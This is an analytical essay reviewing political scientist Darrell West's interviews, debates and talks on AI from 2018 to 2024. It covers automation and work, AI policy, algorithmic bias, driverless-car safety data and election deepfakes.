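# Darrell West on artificial intelligence in interviews, podcasts and public talks

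## Darrell West and the book talks of 2018 to 2021

Darrell M. West is an American political scientist who studies how new technology changes government, politics and work. He earned his doctorate at Indiana University in 1981, taught political science and public policy at Brown University for 26 years, and directed Brown's Taubman Center for Public Policy from 2000 to 2008. He then moved to the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. His Brookings staff page, *Darrell M. West*, lists him as a senior fellow in the Center for Technology Innovation and a former vice president and director of Governance Studies. All his degrees are in political science, and his talks on AI are mostly about laws, institutions and who is hurt by change.

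As a guest, West argues for positions on artificial intelligence, usually ones he has already set out in a book. He says much less on TechTank, the Brookings technology podcast he hosts with his colleague Nicol Turner Lee. There he interviews other people, as in an episode on gig work that the national-security site Lawfare carries, so his questions are weak evidence of what he believes.

### Shorter hours and a wider definition of work

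West launched his book *The Future of Work: Robots, AI, and Automation* at Brookings on 14 May 2018 with a lecture, then chaired the panel that discussed it. Four days later he discussed the book on the Brookings Cafeteria, an interview podcast. According to Brookings' summary of the episode, *How artificial intelligence will change the future of work*, West argued that machines will let people produce more in fewer hours, and that society must therefore change its definition of work.

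West explained his reasoning at the book launch, transcribed in Brookings' *The Future of Work* (2018). Americans get much of their social protection through paid work. Permanent employees receive health insurance and pension contributions from their employer, and Social Security, the state pension, requires a minimum number of quarters in work. If machines reduce the hours of paid work, or firms replace permanent staff with temporary ones, people lose that protection. West wanted to count more of what people do as work, starting with parenting, and pointed to the United Kingdom, where he said volunteers earn credits towards social benefits. He also wanted to separate benefits from jobs, so that people who lost their jobs would keep their benefits. He suggested a 30-hour week too, with employers hiring more people to cover the lost hours.

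The 30-hour week is the least developed of these ideas. Someone who goes from 40 hours to 30 at the same hourly wage loses a quarter of their pay, and West did not say who would cover the loss. He admitted that the question of who pays for the whole package "looms large". He was more precise about basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, and warned that people use the name for two different policies. In the liberal version, each person gets $2,000 a month on top of existing benefits, while in the conservative version the $2,000 replaces those benefits.

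In the lecture, West cited five studies of how many jobs were at risk, with estimates from 14 percent of the workforce (the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries) to 54 percent (Bruegel, a European think tank). He said that unemployment among young black men already stood at 33 percent, and that adding even the lowest estimate would take it to about 50. This sum does not work, because it treats every affected worker as someone who loses a job and never finds another. A few minutes later, West himself said that technology would create many new jobs. Molly Kinder of New America, another think tank, was more careful on the panel. On whether the future holds more jobs or fewer, she said, "anyone who predicts the answer is guessing".

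West's argument about business models was stronger. AT&T, one of the two largest American companies in 1962, employed 564,000 people. Apple in 2017 was worth 40 times as much and employed 116,000. These figures show that a company can now become enormous without hiring many people, though a few giant firms can't prove that total employment will fall. The change matters a good deal in a country where employers provide health insurance.

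*When the Robots Come*, a review by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, took the book's message to be that job prospects in general are bleak. But on stage, West said the country was on the edge of either dystopia or utopia, depending on how government, business and schools responded. By July 2020 he had shifted his emphasis further, telling an interviewer that he worried less about lost jobs than about a mismatch between the new jobs and people's skills.

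His remedy for the mismatch is lifelong learning. Americans now invest in education until about age 25, and West wants them to retrain at around 30, 40, 50 and 60 through employers' courses, online classes and certificate programmes. In 2018 he proposed "citizen learning accounts" from which people could draw to pay for this. Kinder said at the launch that half of Americans could not cover an unexpected $400 expense, and that colleges do not design their courses for working adults with families. West had named radiologists as an occupation at risk, because software reads scans well, and ethicists as one in demand. The 2020 interviewer, amused by these forecasts, asked whether the radiologists would have to retrain as ethicists, and West answered, "Perhaps."

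In January 2021 West took the argument to a podcast for lawyers who represent injured workers. In Legal Talk Network's *The Future of Work* (2021), he argued that Americans had faced this kind of change before. When industrialisation brought new risks for workers, the country responded with Social Security, unemployment insurance and workers' compensation, which pays people hurt on the job. West called for a similar new social contract, with changes to the rules on tax, welfare, education and benefits that would spread the gains of automation. He told the hosts that he had worked for two organisations in his adult life but that young people should expect six to nine employers, so benefits must move with workers from job to job.

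Proposition 22 was the hard case. California's legislature had passed a law making it harder for companies to class their workers as independent contractors, who get no benefits. Uber, Lyft and similar firms spent about $200 million on a ballot measure to exempt themselves, and in November 2020 some 58 percent of voters backed it (West remembered the figure as 62). West said he did not know why. The advertising might have persuaded them, or they might have opposed the regulation. One of the hosts had read, he could not recall where, that many people voted yes believing they were protecting the drivers. West concluded that the public needed an education campaign, though this would do little if voters had understood the measure and liked it.

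In 2018, West said the biggest obstacle was cultural. He could not predict whether Americans would see a person's fate as that person's own responsibility or as everyone's, or whether they would give up 20, 30 or 40 percent of their income to support others. California's contractor law required a much smaller sacrifice, but the liberal state's voters still chose to exempt Uber and Lyft from it.

### What counts as AI, and who decides

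West's next book about AI was *Turning Point: Policymaking in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, written with John R. Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings. It came out in July 2020, and West spent the following months talking about it. In GoLocalProv's *Public Policy is Crucial in AI Moving Forward* (2020), he called AI "the transformative technology of our time", a phrase he used in nearly every interview. Benjamin Wittes, the editor of Lawfare and a Brookings fellow, conducted the most searching of these on 17 July, although he called his guests "my two bosses". The Cafeteria rebroadcast the interview two weeks later, and the transcript is Brookings' *Will artificial intelligence lead to utopia or dystopia?* (2020). Reddit users also asked some sharp questions when West held an open question-and-answer session there. The session took place no earlier than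 13 July 2020, the date of a glossary he linked to in his replies.

Wittes began by asking whether AI is distinct enough to organise policy around, given that computers had been sifting large data sets and choosing people's adverts for years. West defined AI as software that learns from the figures, words or pictures people give it and uses what it has learned to make "intelligent decisions". He said intelligence, learning and adaptability separate it from earlier software. This definition works for a general audience, but it uses "intelligent" to explain artificial intelligence, and the advertising systems Wittes mentioned seem to fit it.

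A Reddit user who sat on the boards of two machine-learning companies raised the same issue. The companies made the kind of software that detects faults in computer networks, learns from earlier repairs and fixes new faults by itself. It met the definition in the Brookings glossary, but the user still refused to call it AI. West agreed that people use both terms loosely and that general AI, able to handle many kinds of task, was a long way off. He never said whether the network software counted as AI. That hardly matters in a book talk, but a company facing a new law would want to know whether the law covered its product.

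West separates AI problems that affect every sector from those specific to one. The first group includes fairness, bias (especially racial bias), privacy, human safety, and systems whose decisions outsiders cannot follow. He explained the distinction more fully in a long interview with Andy Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books. The United States, he said, has fairly strong privacy rules for schools and hospitals but weak ones for online shopping. Because many kinds of business face the same privacy issues, and a weakness in one sector exposes the others, he argued that privacy needs a rule covering all sectors, while a problem found only in hospitals needs a rule for hospitals.

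The last item on his list is who decides, which he considers the distinctive part of the book. For decades, he says, the country left decisions about technology to private companies, and now the public and the regulators want a say. When Wittes asked at the end of the interview whether any principle of governance could cover so broad a subject, West returned to this question and proposed bringing together coders, ethicists and social scientists. He offered Fitch a model, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal body that gathers experts on a technical problem and issues recommendations. These proposals leave open who prevails when the experts recommend one thing and a company prefers another. A Reddit user asked him nearly the same question, which agency, if any, could halt a company's development of a dangerous AI. West answered that the Department of Transportation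 oversees cars, the Food and Drug Administration some medical uses and local authorities the schools, but he named no agency with the power to stop development.

The book's more concrete proposals have a similar gap. At a Brookings webinar on 10 August 2020, West and Allen urged companies to hire ethicists, adopt ethics codes and set up boards to review products before release. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that West also wanted Congress to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, the advisory body it closed in the 1990s, and wanted rules for "AI impact statements" modelled on environmental impact statements. According to Brookings' recap of the event, *Why the world is at a turning point with artificial intelligence* (2020), private companies building large, publicly funded systems would produce the statements. That leaves out much commercial AI, including the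 online retail that West complained to Fitch was under-regulated. Lawmakers can ignore an advisory office, and a company can overrule a review board it appoints. The plainest proposal, to enforce existing privacy, discrimination and competition laws, had the most force behind it.

### Two ways that software becomes biased

West goes into the most detail about how automated systems work when he discusses algorithmic bias, which means that a system produces systematically worse or unfair results for some groups of people. He gave Wittes two examples and treats both as cases of bad data, but they go wrong in different ways.

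The first example is facial recognition. Developers train such a system on a large collection of photographs, and it adjusts itself until it can tell those faces apart. If most of the faces are white, the system learns mainly to distinguish white faces. Its mistakes on other faces barely lower its overall score, so training does little to correct them. The resulting system is accurate for white people and less accurate for everyone else. West recommends training on more representative photographs, which is sound advice for this particular fault.

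Wittes doubted that the data explained everything, because people also teach the software what judgements to make, and their prejudices can enter before any data does. The reply, which the transcript attributes to Allen, was about lending. Banks once refused mortgages to whole neighbourhoods. Software that isn't given an applicant's race can have much the same effect through proxies, which are other facts about a person that correlate with race, and a more representative data set would not fix that.

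It also would not fix West's second example, which he called the worst he had seen. Many jurisdictions, he said, use their existing records to predict who is likely to commit another crime, and direct the police based on the results. A past conviction raises the predicted risk. But because of discrimination in the justice system, members of some minorities are more likely to have a conviction, so the software scores them as more dangerous. Officials then act on the scores, which reinforces the original bias. Even if the records included every conviction in the county and had no errors, the predictions would still be skewed, because convictions depend partly on how the police and courts treat people.

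In this account, West conflates scoring an individual for prison or probation with deciding which streets to patrol, though harm arises differently in each. He named no jurisdiction, product or study, and did not answer the argument a defender of these tools would make, that past convictions help somewhat to predict future ones. He also left out the difficult question of how much of the gap between groups comes from policing and how much from offending.

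When a Reddit user asked whether AI could detect bias inherited from arrest records, and who would then check the AI, West said that it could help with clear-cut cases but that developers needed better training data. He also recommended that independent firms audit systems for unequal effects across groups, and he suggested to Fitch local pilot projects and monitoring of results for different groups. An audit of results can catch bias whether it came from the photographs, the proxies or the courts.

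### Liability, and notes in the code

Throughout these talks West rejects technological determinism, the view that technology itself decides what happens to society. His clearest example is driverless cars. Wittes asked who would be responsible when a Tesla on autopilot fails, a question the law had left almost entirely unsettled in 2020. In an ordinary crash, West said, the fault nearly always lies with one of the people involved, and the lawyers argue over which. When there is no driver, more parties could be at fault. They include the human operator, if the car has one, the maker of the car or its computers, and whoever wrote the software that combines the readings from the cameras and the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

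West expected self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers, and he was hopeful about resolving the confusion over liability. He argued that societies deal with the harms of technology through laws, policies and regulations, and that they can write a liability rule, so the difficulty was "really not a problem of the technology". He told Fitch that the United States faced a further complication, because states and localities make many of the rules for cars. A manufacturer cannot build one model for Montana and another for Illinois, he said, so the country would have to rethink which level of government decides.

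The argument holds for cars, where a crash is visible and someone knows they have been hurt. It applies less easily to the bias cases. Someone kept in prison because of a biased score may never learn that the score was wrong, and so may never sue. Wittes had already remarked that most of the fears his guests took seriously concerned software making judgements about people, where the basis for the decision is hardest to see.

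West wants developers to annotate their code at each major decision point, because AI products contain millions of lines of code, too many even for professionals to follow. If a system later does harm, outsiders could use the notes to find where it went wrong. The Lawfare transcript attributes this idea to Allen, but its speaker labels are not always reliable, and West proposed it under his own name to Fitch and on Reddit.

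Annotated code would help an investigator learn why the developers chose one data set over another, or where they set the threshold for refusing a loan. It would help much less in explaining to an applicant why the system refused their loan. Under West's definition, AI systems learn, and much of their behaviour comes from numbers they adjust during training. No programmer wrote those numbers or could add a note explaining them. When a Reddit user asked whether there was a measurable minimum of transparency that a lay person could understand, West suggested annotated code but didn't specify a minimum.

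### Musk, caretaking and alignment on Reddit

West gave his bluntest answers in the Reddit session, partly because he kept most of them to a few sentences. When two people asked about Elon Musk's warnings, he told one that Musk was right to be afraid, "but not for the reasons he gives", and told the other that the warnings were overblown. These replies are consistent, because West dismissed the idea of robots enslaving humanity and named bias, lack of transparency, unfairness and threats to human safety as the dangers that deserved attention. He said machine consciousness was generations away.

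West repeated his 2018 argument about work and widened it a little. He said the definition of work should include parenting, caretaking and recognised volunteering, and that the hard part is attaching pay and benefits to them. He suggested national family leave as one way to do this, which is much more specific than anything in the summary of the Cafeteria episode. He did not think the economy would run out of jobs, and he expected software to assist more people than it replaced.

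West sometimes answered a different question from the one he was asked. When asked what policy could stop someone from building a cheap drone that picks out its target by face, he talked about limits on facial recognition by the police and in shops. A user who had been reading about AI safety asked for the best current strategies for keeping a sophisticated system's goals in line with those of its creators, a problem known as alignment. West replied that the best strategy was to build ethics into design and deployment from the start, and that organisations should hire ethicists and set up internal review.

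This answers part of the question. Somebody has to decide what a system is for and whom it might hurt, and an ethicist consulted early may well stop a company from building the wrong thing. But the user had asked about the next stage, when the creators have settled on a goal and need to know whether training has given the system that goal and whether the system will keep to it in situations nobody tested. Hiring ethicists does not provide a way to find that out. West also talked about society's values, while the question was about the creators' goals. The two can conflict, since a system that faithfully serves a dishonest company is aligned in the user's sense but harmful by West's standard.

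The same slippage occurs in another exchange in the session, when a user asked whether a system that reached discriminatory conclusions by itself would still count as AI if programmers forbade it to do so. West said that AI should align with human values, and that a system which chooses to discriminate deserves the same punishment as a person who does. Software can't be meaningfully fined or imprisoned, so the penalty would have to fall on the company that built or used it. West had told Wittes that this question of liability was still almost completely unresolved.

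## The 2022 debate with Daron Acemoglu

On 2 September 2022 West debated Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist, on a podcast from Intelligence Squared US, now called Open to Debate. The host, John Donvan, asked whether artificial intelligence would do more harm than good. Acemoglu said yes and West said no (Open to Debate, 2022, transcript). Acemoglu had already made his case at Brookings, West's own institution, where he argued that AI without proper regulation could damage competition and privacy, fuel inequality and fail to make workers more productive (Brookings, *The promises and risks of artificial intelligence*, 2021).

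Acemoglu said that AI would do more harm than good "on its current path", while West promised great advantages "if we get the policy right". Both statements can be true. The two men disagreed over whether the United States would get the policy right, and how long people would suffer before it did.

### How law catches up with technology

West argued from history that new technologies, such as the printing press, television and the car, nearly always cause problems at first, and that the harm falls as people respond with laws, policies and regulations. He said AI is still at the first stage, and that companies left to themselves have misused people's data and produced biased systems. He blamed public policy rather than the technology for this.

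His main example was the car, which was dangerous until seat belts, airbags and other devices lowered the death rate. He is right that the rate fell. According to the federal road safety agency NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2022* (2024), it dropped 60 percent, from 3.35 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 1975 to 1.33 in 2022. But Americans drove far more in 2022, so the number of deaths fell only slightly, from 44,525 to 42,514. The gains also went mostly to people inside cars, and pedestrian deaths in 2022 were the highest since 1981. The response was also slow, since the United States did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, six decades after Ford began selling the Model T.

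Acemoglu objected that West seemed to believe societies adjust to new technology automatically. In his reading of history, adjustment is haphazard, often needs major political change and sometimes fails. He added that taking adjustment for granted makes failure more likely, presumably because people stop pressing for change.

West denied that anything was automatic. He said people can make different choices and had begun to because of the techlash, the backlash against large technology companies. He cited California's privacy law. He argued that the state is so big that companies cannot build one kind of AI for California and another for Utah or Nevada, so a strict law there protects everyone. He also mentioned European privacy enforcement, city rules on Airbnb rentals and tighter regulation of gig work.

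These examples show governments passing laws, which is only the second step of West's argument. He gave no evidence that the laws had reduced privacy abuses. The point about California's size is weaker for software than for cars, because a website can easily offer different privacy choices to visitors from California and Utah. Gig work was also an awkward choice, because California's voters had exempted Uber and Lyft from the state's contractor law less than two years before.

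Acemoglu said he agreed with most of this, but he thought West's history was too cheerful. Medieval Europe had much better mills than earlier societies, but for several hundred years lords and religious authorities held a monopoly on them, charged peasants exorbitant prices and stopped them from using their own hand mills. The textile machines of the British Industrial Revolution brought most textile workers lower wages, longer days and worse conditions, and Acemoglu said things took more than a century to improve.

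West could have replied that peasants and early factory workers had no vote, and that a democracy may respond sooner. But Donvan moved the discussion on to jobs, and West never addressed the mills or the factories. By then both men accepted that adjustment is possible but not guaranteed. West expected public anger to lead to new laws, while Acemoglu said he was "not super optimistic" about change on the necessary scale in American politics as it stood. Acemoglu made the stronger case in this exchange, because even in West's favourite example the adjustment took most of a lifetime.

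### Taxes, wages and the equal decades

West conceded that AI was "currently an engine for inequality" but thought tax and welfare policy was a bigger cause. He said some very large technology companies paid only 5 to 10 percent in corporate tax. He argued that inequality was high from the 1920s to the late 1940s, then fell until the 1970s because of public investment, tax changes and programmes such as Social Security and unemployment compensation. Since then, he argued, tax policy had favoured the rich and inequality had grown again. He said inequality could fall if the country paired new technology with the right taxes and benefits.

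The dates don't quite fit his argument, because Congress created both Social Security and unemployment insurance in 1935, in the middle of the period he called unequal. If these programmes did reduce inequality, they took a decade or more to do it.

Acemoglu agreed that American tax policy was "horrendous" and the safety net weak. But he said that his own research and that of others showed automation had been a major source of inequality and stagnant wages over the previous four decades. Companies used robots to do factory workers' tasks and software to do office workers' tasks. Incomes then fell for the groups who specialised in those tasks, which accounted for much of the rise in inequality. Nearly all of this happened before modern AI, which he expected to continue the trend.

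He also gave a different explanation for the more equal decades of the 1940s, 1950s and 1960s. Factory and clerical jobs drove wage growth then, he said, because companies kept giving those workers new tasks and capabilities. After 1980, he said, companies used digital technology largely to eliminate those workers' jobs or some of their tasks.

West had given the hopeful example of mobile phones, which let farmers and fishers in poor countries find buyers beyond their local market. Acemoglu called the example brilliant and used it to support his own side. He traced it to the economist Rob Jensen's work on fishermen in Kerala, India, and pointed out that the phones had given the fishermen better information and let them do more, without automating anything. Acemoglu thought that any technology's effect on workers depends on how much it replaces them and how much it gives them new abilities,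 and that AI was going too far towards replacement.

The taxes and benefits in West's remedy mainly change what people have left after they are paid, whereas Acemoglu was describing a fall in the pay itself. A higher tax on Apple could fund a clerk's health insurance, but it would not make the clerk's skills more valuable to an employer. To address that, West recommended lifelong learning, as he had in earlier talks. Retraining helps if companies are creating new tasks for people to learn, but if they mostly use technology to remove tasks, more workers will compete for fewer openings.

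Neither man estimated how much his preferred cause contributed to inequality, and Donvan told them he would not ask for an estimate. Acemoglu named no particular study of automation, so a listener could not check his claim. Still, he described how automation lowers wages, while West mainly pointed out that inequality and tax policy had changed together.

### Technological determinism and business models

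Late in the episode Donvan asked Acemoglu how AI damages democracy. Acemoglu blamed the way platforms such as Facebook and YouTube make money. They sell advertising, so they try to keep people on the site, and their algorithms learn from users' data what will keep each person interested. Sensational and extreme material holds attention well, so the platforms spread more of it. Acemoglu stressed that the algorithms were simple and that the damage came from the data and the incentive.

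West called the information on social media "extremely toxic", but he saw greater threats to democracy in voter suppression, gerrymandering (drawing electoral districts to favour one party) and the Electoral College, which can give the presidency to the candidate with fewer votes. He therefore warned against technological determinism, saying that people who blame technology for their problems conclude that it is too powerful to resist and feel helpless.

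Acemoglu replied that he was not a determinist either, since he had blamed particular business models, which people chose and could change. But he thought changing them would be very difficult, and that the harm from concentrated data would continue unless they changed. He kept to this view in a 2024 lecture, where he called the current path of AI "inimical to human flourishing" and said that different institutions could lead to a better one, according to Oxford Martin School's *'Redesigning AI' with Professor Daron Acemoglu* (2024).

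West's objection therefore did not answer the argument he was disputing. It was also partly about morale, but a discouraging belief can still be true. It would have been more useful to ask which law would change how the platforms make money. Even with new taxes and benefits, a company funded by advertising would have the same reason to keep people scrolling. Privacy law comes closer, because it can limit the data used to target ads, but West did not connect it to the platforms' business model.

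### Superintelligence "in 500 years"

Donvan then brought up Elon Musk's warnings that AI might one day want humans out of the way. West, who had already dismissed such fears on Reddit, said Musk was "just completely wrong". He argued that most AI was very good at only one thing, such as tabulating data or analysing scientific papers. Superintelligence would need to be good at ten or a hundred things, as people are, and it was hard to build an algorithm like that. "Maybe in 500 years we'll need to worry about that," he said. Until then he would worry about nearer problems, such as bias.

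Acemoglu agreed "300%". He saw no feasible path from the AI of the time to anything resembling superintelligence, and he thought talk of it distracted people from more relevant problems.

The same episode contained evidence against West's premise. Donvan had put the debate question to a system from Anthropic, an AI company, and read out its answer, which was that AI would probably do more good than harm. The answer listed benefits such as disease diagnosis and risks including job losses and the loss of control over advanced AI. West laughed and said, "That is exactly my view", although about 20 minutes later he said he wasn't worried about superintelligent machines at all. He described the system as a more sophisticated form of content analysis, which finds the most frequent arguments in what other people have written. Acemoglu compared it to a parrot. But a program that can answer a question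 on almost any subject is hard to describe as single-purpose, even if it understands little. OpenAI released another such program, ChatGPT, less than three months after the episode.

By late 2026 the premise is false. A single general-purpose model can write software, interpret images, prove new theorems and answer questions in most academic fields. It can also work as an agent, carrying out long tasks with little supervision, and agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

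This does not show that AI will enslave anyone. A very capable system might still do what people tell it, and West could have argued that people would keep control. But he relied on AI being narrow, and that argument no longer works. Even in 2022 it was a weak basis for a forecast, because the limits of current systems are a poor guide to how quickly engineers will overcome them. He gave no calculation for the 500 years and probably just meant "not in our lifetimes".

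### Driverless cars

West's claims about driverless cars are easier to check. In the 2020 interview transcribed by Brookings, he said the United States had over 40,000 road deaths a year and that 90 percent of accidents involved some human error, such as drunkenness or distraction. He called driverless cars "definitely safer" because software does not get drunk or distracted. In the debate, he put the deaths at 44,000 and said 90 percent of them involved drunk or distracted driving. The 90 percent claim he made in the debate is much stronger, because sober and attentive drivers also make mistakes.

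Both death totals were somewhat high. NHTSA's *Distracted Driving in 2022* (2024) gives 36,355 deaths for 2019, the last full year before the interview, and 43,230 for 2021, the last before the debate. West's 90 percent figure, as he stated it in 2022, was badly wrong. Crashes with an alcohol-impaired driver accounted for 32 percent of deaths that year, and crashes in which the police reported distraction accounted for 8 percent. Police reports can miss distraction, and an estimate based on observing drivers puts its share at 29 percent of all crashes in 2019. Even with that higher share, and assuming no crash involved both alcohol and distraction, the total would be about 61 percent.

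West gave no source, but his 2020 version resembles a figure in NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2018). Investigators examined 5,470 crashes from 2005 to 2007 and looked for the "critical reason", often the last failure before the crash. They assigned it to the driver in 94 percent of cases. NHTSA warns that this does not mean the driver caused the crash or was at fault. If someone takes a badly designed bend too fast, the critical reason may be the driver's speed, even though a better road would have prevented the crash. About a third of the drivers' errors were bad decisions, such as misjudging a gap or what another driver would do. Software can make those mistakes too, so the fact that it does not get drunk is not enough to show that it is safer.

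The best evidence now comes from Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It calculates that they had 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury, and 95 percent fewer causing serious injury or death, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets.

The company has an interest in the result, but an independent study had similar findings. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported 68 percent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than for human drivers, over about 50 million driverless miles. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than that of human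 drivers. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the study found 81 percent fewer injury crashes. Part of that gap may be because driverless cars often travel empty, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out, so there are fewer people to hurt.

West was therefore probably right that these cars are safer on city streets, though his reasoning was poor. His claim about deaths is harder to confirm. At the 2022 national rate, human drivers covering Waymo's 271 million miles would have had crashes that killed three or four people, too few for a reliable comparison. Robotaxis also can't have reduced national traffic deaths much yet. Deaths fell to about 36,640 in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), but Waymo's total driverless miles equal less than a hundredth of one percent of the miles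 Americans drove in 2022 alone.

He also predicted in the debate that driverless cars would become much more common within 10 to 20 years, starting with taxis, ride-sharing and trucking before ordinary people bought them. His prediction about taxis came true sooner than he expected. By November 2026, Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*) and had 13 operating areas in the United States (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The forecast wasn't especially daring, because Waymo had offered the public driverless rides around Phoenix since 2020.

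Freeways have been more difficult. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. A sober, attentive human driver would rarely make either mistake. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reported that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" and banned it on 11 November. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. After the ban, it stopped offering freeway rides nationwide.

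The ban is better evidence for West's view of law than anything he cited in the debate. California had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, and when the company's corrections failed, the state acted within a week. It could do so because driverless cars, unlike the advertising systems that worried Acemoglu, need the state's permission to operate.

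## Generative AI, deepfakes and elections, 2023 and 2024

West's subject changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. His earlier talks were about AI systems that companies and public agencies built, and how those systems' mistakes harmed ordinary people. Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request, let ordinary people use the technology themselves, including those who wanted to deceive others. In May 2023, the day after OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee, West wrote in Brookings' *Senate hearing highlights AI harms and need for tougher regulation* (2023) that ChatGPT had "democratized technology" by bringing great computing power to search, data analysis and software. He kept using the word "democratized" in interviews, but increasingly to warn that anybody could now make a deepfake, a realistic fake image,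 recording or video of a real person.

In July 2023 West was still discussing economic topics, including productivity growth, inequality and financial stability, along with misinformation, on *Artificial intelligence* (2023), a podcast from OMFIF, a think tank on central banking. But the reporters who quoted him were mostly writing about the coming presidential election. In *Deepfaking it* (2023), a Reuters story published by Inquirer News, West said voters would find it very hard to tell real material from fake, and he feared fakes that "drop right before the election", too late for anyone to remove them. The same story cited DeepMedia, a company that works on detecting fakes, which said that cloning a voice cost $10,000 until late 2022, but that start-ups were offering it for a few dollars by May 2023.

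That November, Chopra (2023), in *White House 2024*, quoted West's prediction of "a Wild West of campaign claims and counter-claims". West added that nobody knew how these claims would affect the vote. Three days later Brookings released *AI will affect the 2024 elections* (2023), a TechTank episode in which West interviewed his colleague Elaine Kamarck about deepfakes and campaigns. In February 2024 he discussed the subject on a local television programme in Rhode Island, which Paolino Properties (2024) advertised as covering the "polarizing future of AI". By August he and Kamarck had written a book, *Lies That Kill: A Citizen's Guide to Disinformation*.

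### Why false stories travel further

West gave his fullest account on 10 October 2024, less than four weeks before the election, in an interview with Katie Dunn Tenpas on the Brookings podcast Democracy in Question. Brookings published the transcript as *How do artificial intelligence and disinformation impact elections?* (2024). West described two changes that make each other worse. Local news is disappearing across the country, so people have lost one way to hold the powerful to account. Meanwhile, generative AI works from typed requests and templates, so people no longer need technical training to make a fake video. They can make one in minutes, post it, and have bots (automated accounts) push it to millions of people. National journalists still check facts, but West said false stories now appear faster than anyone can check them.

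The loss of local news probably matters most for lies about local matters, a distinction West did not make. A town newspaper can quickly check whether a polling station has moved, but it can do little about a fake picture of a presidential candidate that millions of people have seen on X.

His most striking example was a call to Ben Cardin, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. By West's account, someone used a deepfake to impersonate a former Ukrainian foreign minister and tried to get Cardin to say that the United States supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. The voice was convincing, and Cardin became suspicious only when the caller kept asking leading questions. West said American intelligence believed Russia was behind the call.

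The story shows how good the technology had become, but it also undermines some of West's advice. On the radio programme On Point, transcribed in New England Public Media's *AI's influence on election 2024* (2024), he said fakes were "very indistinguishable from reality", and a few minutes later told listeners to distrust a voice that sounded "a little tinny". In CNN's *AI, Disinformation, and the 2024 Election* (2024), he suggested counting the fingers in a picture. These tests catch bad fakes, but someone who counts five fingers may then trust a good fake more. Cardin noticed what the caller wanted from him, a test that still works when the picture and sound are perfect.

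Kamarck recommended something similar at the launch of their book, transcribed in Brookings' *Strategies for People to Protect Themselves from Disinformation* (2024). She asked people to consider whether a story made sense before passing it on. Her example was the claim that Donald Trump had staged the first attempt on his life. She questioned whether he would really have hired an inexperienced 20-year-old to shoot so close to his head.

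At the same event, West said that what surprised him most in his research was how profitable lying is. Websites sell subscriptions, advertising and merchandise to people who enjoy a false story. He took a historical example from the economists Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt, who found that the Ku Klux Klan raised $25 million in 1924, worth more than $300 million today. Members had to buy their robes from the Klan and could not sew their own. West also stressed the role of organised networks, which pick up a rumour and spread it for political ends. He said a false story that September about immigrants eating cats and dogs in Springfield, Ohio, began with one person's almost random comment. Reporters later traced the woman who made it, and she was embarrassed.

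None of this requires AI, and neither did Pizzagate, the 2016 conspiracy theory that opens the book. Its believers decided that "cheese pizza" in leaked Democratic emails was code for child pornography, and a man with a gun went to a Washington pizza restaurant to free the children and found none. If profit, polarisation and organised networks were enough to produce Pizzagate, cheaper fakes may add less than West's interviews suggested. He partly accepted this, telling the audience that disinformation is "not just about the technology", which is consistent with his long-standing rejection of technological determinism.

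### How many votes

In the 2022 debate West had ranked the Electoral College above social media as a threat to democracy, and in 2024 he linked the two. At the book launch he said that national margins usually run to millions of votes, but the Electoral College can make the result depend on 20,000 votes in a handful of states. On CNN he put it at 50,000 votes in two or three states. In GoLocalProv's *Darrell West Discusses “Lies That Kill," Future of AI and Harris’ Momentum*, he feared that the last "three or four percent" of voters would decide based on disinformation.

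The arithmetic is reasonable, since about 43,000 votes across Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin separated Joe Biden from a tie in the Electoral College in 2020. But these figures show only how few votes would need to change, and West never estimated how many votes disinformation would change. When a margin is that small, a television advert or a good rally could also decide the result.

For West's fear to come true, undecided voters had to see the fakes, believe them and vote differently because of them. His favourite example, which he mentioned in at least four appearances, was a fake picture of Kamala Harris in a swimsuit hugging the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Many of the people who enjoyed that picture had presumably already decided to vote against Harris. West said that polarised people want to believe nasty things about their opponents and sometimes share stories they know are false.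 That helps explain why lies spread widely, but it also suggests they change fewer votes than their audience figures imply.

Tenpas asked him how a social scientist could measure the effect of disinformation on the 2016 or 2020 election. West said the data and instruments did not exist. He pointed instead to surveys in which 30, 40 or 50 percent of Americans hold some false belief. Those surveys show a serious problem but can't establish where people got the belief or whether it affected their vote.

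He was more persuasive about trust. When asked to name the worst effect on democracy, he chose discord, because people who share no facts and expect the other side to lie cannot bargain or compromise. Deepfakes can do this damage without fooling anyone. In August 2024 Trump claimed that Harris's campaign had used AI to fake a large crowd at her Michigan rally, although attendees' photographs and videos proved the crowd was real. The CNN presenter, Amara Walker, remarked that the technology lets people deny reality, but the interview ended before West could respond. Warnings like his may even add to the problem, because voters who keep hearing that fakes look completely authentic have an excuse to dismiss genuine pictures they dislike.

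### West's remedies and Turner Lee's

West wanted the big platforms to resume removing blatantly false posts. He told Tenpas that most of them hired people to do this in 2020 but later cut those staff because they did not want to referee between Republicans and Democrats. He singled out X, which had a policy against false narratives but whose owner, Elon Musk, was spreading them himself.

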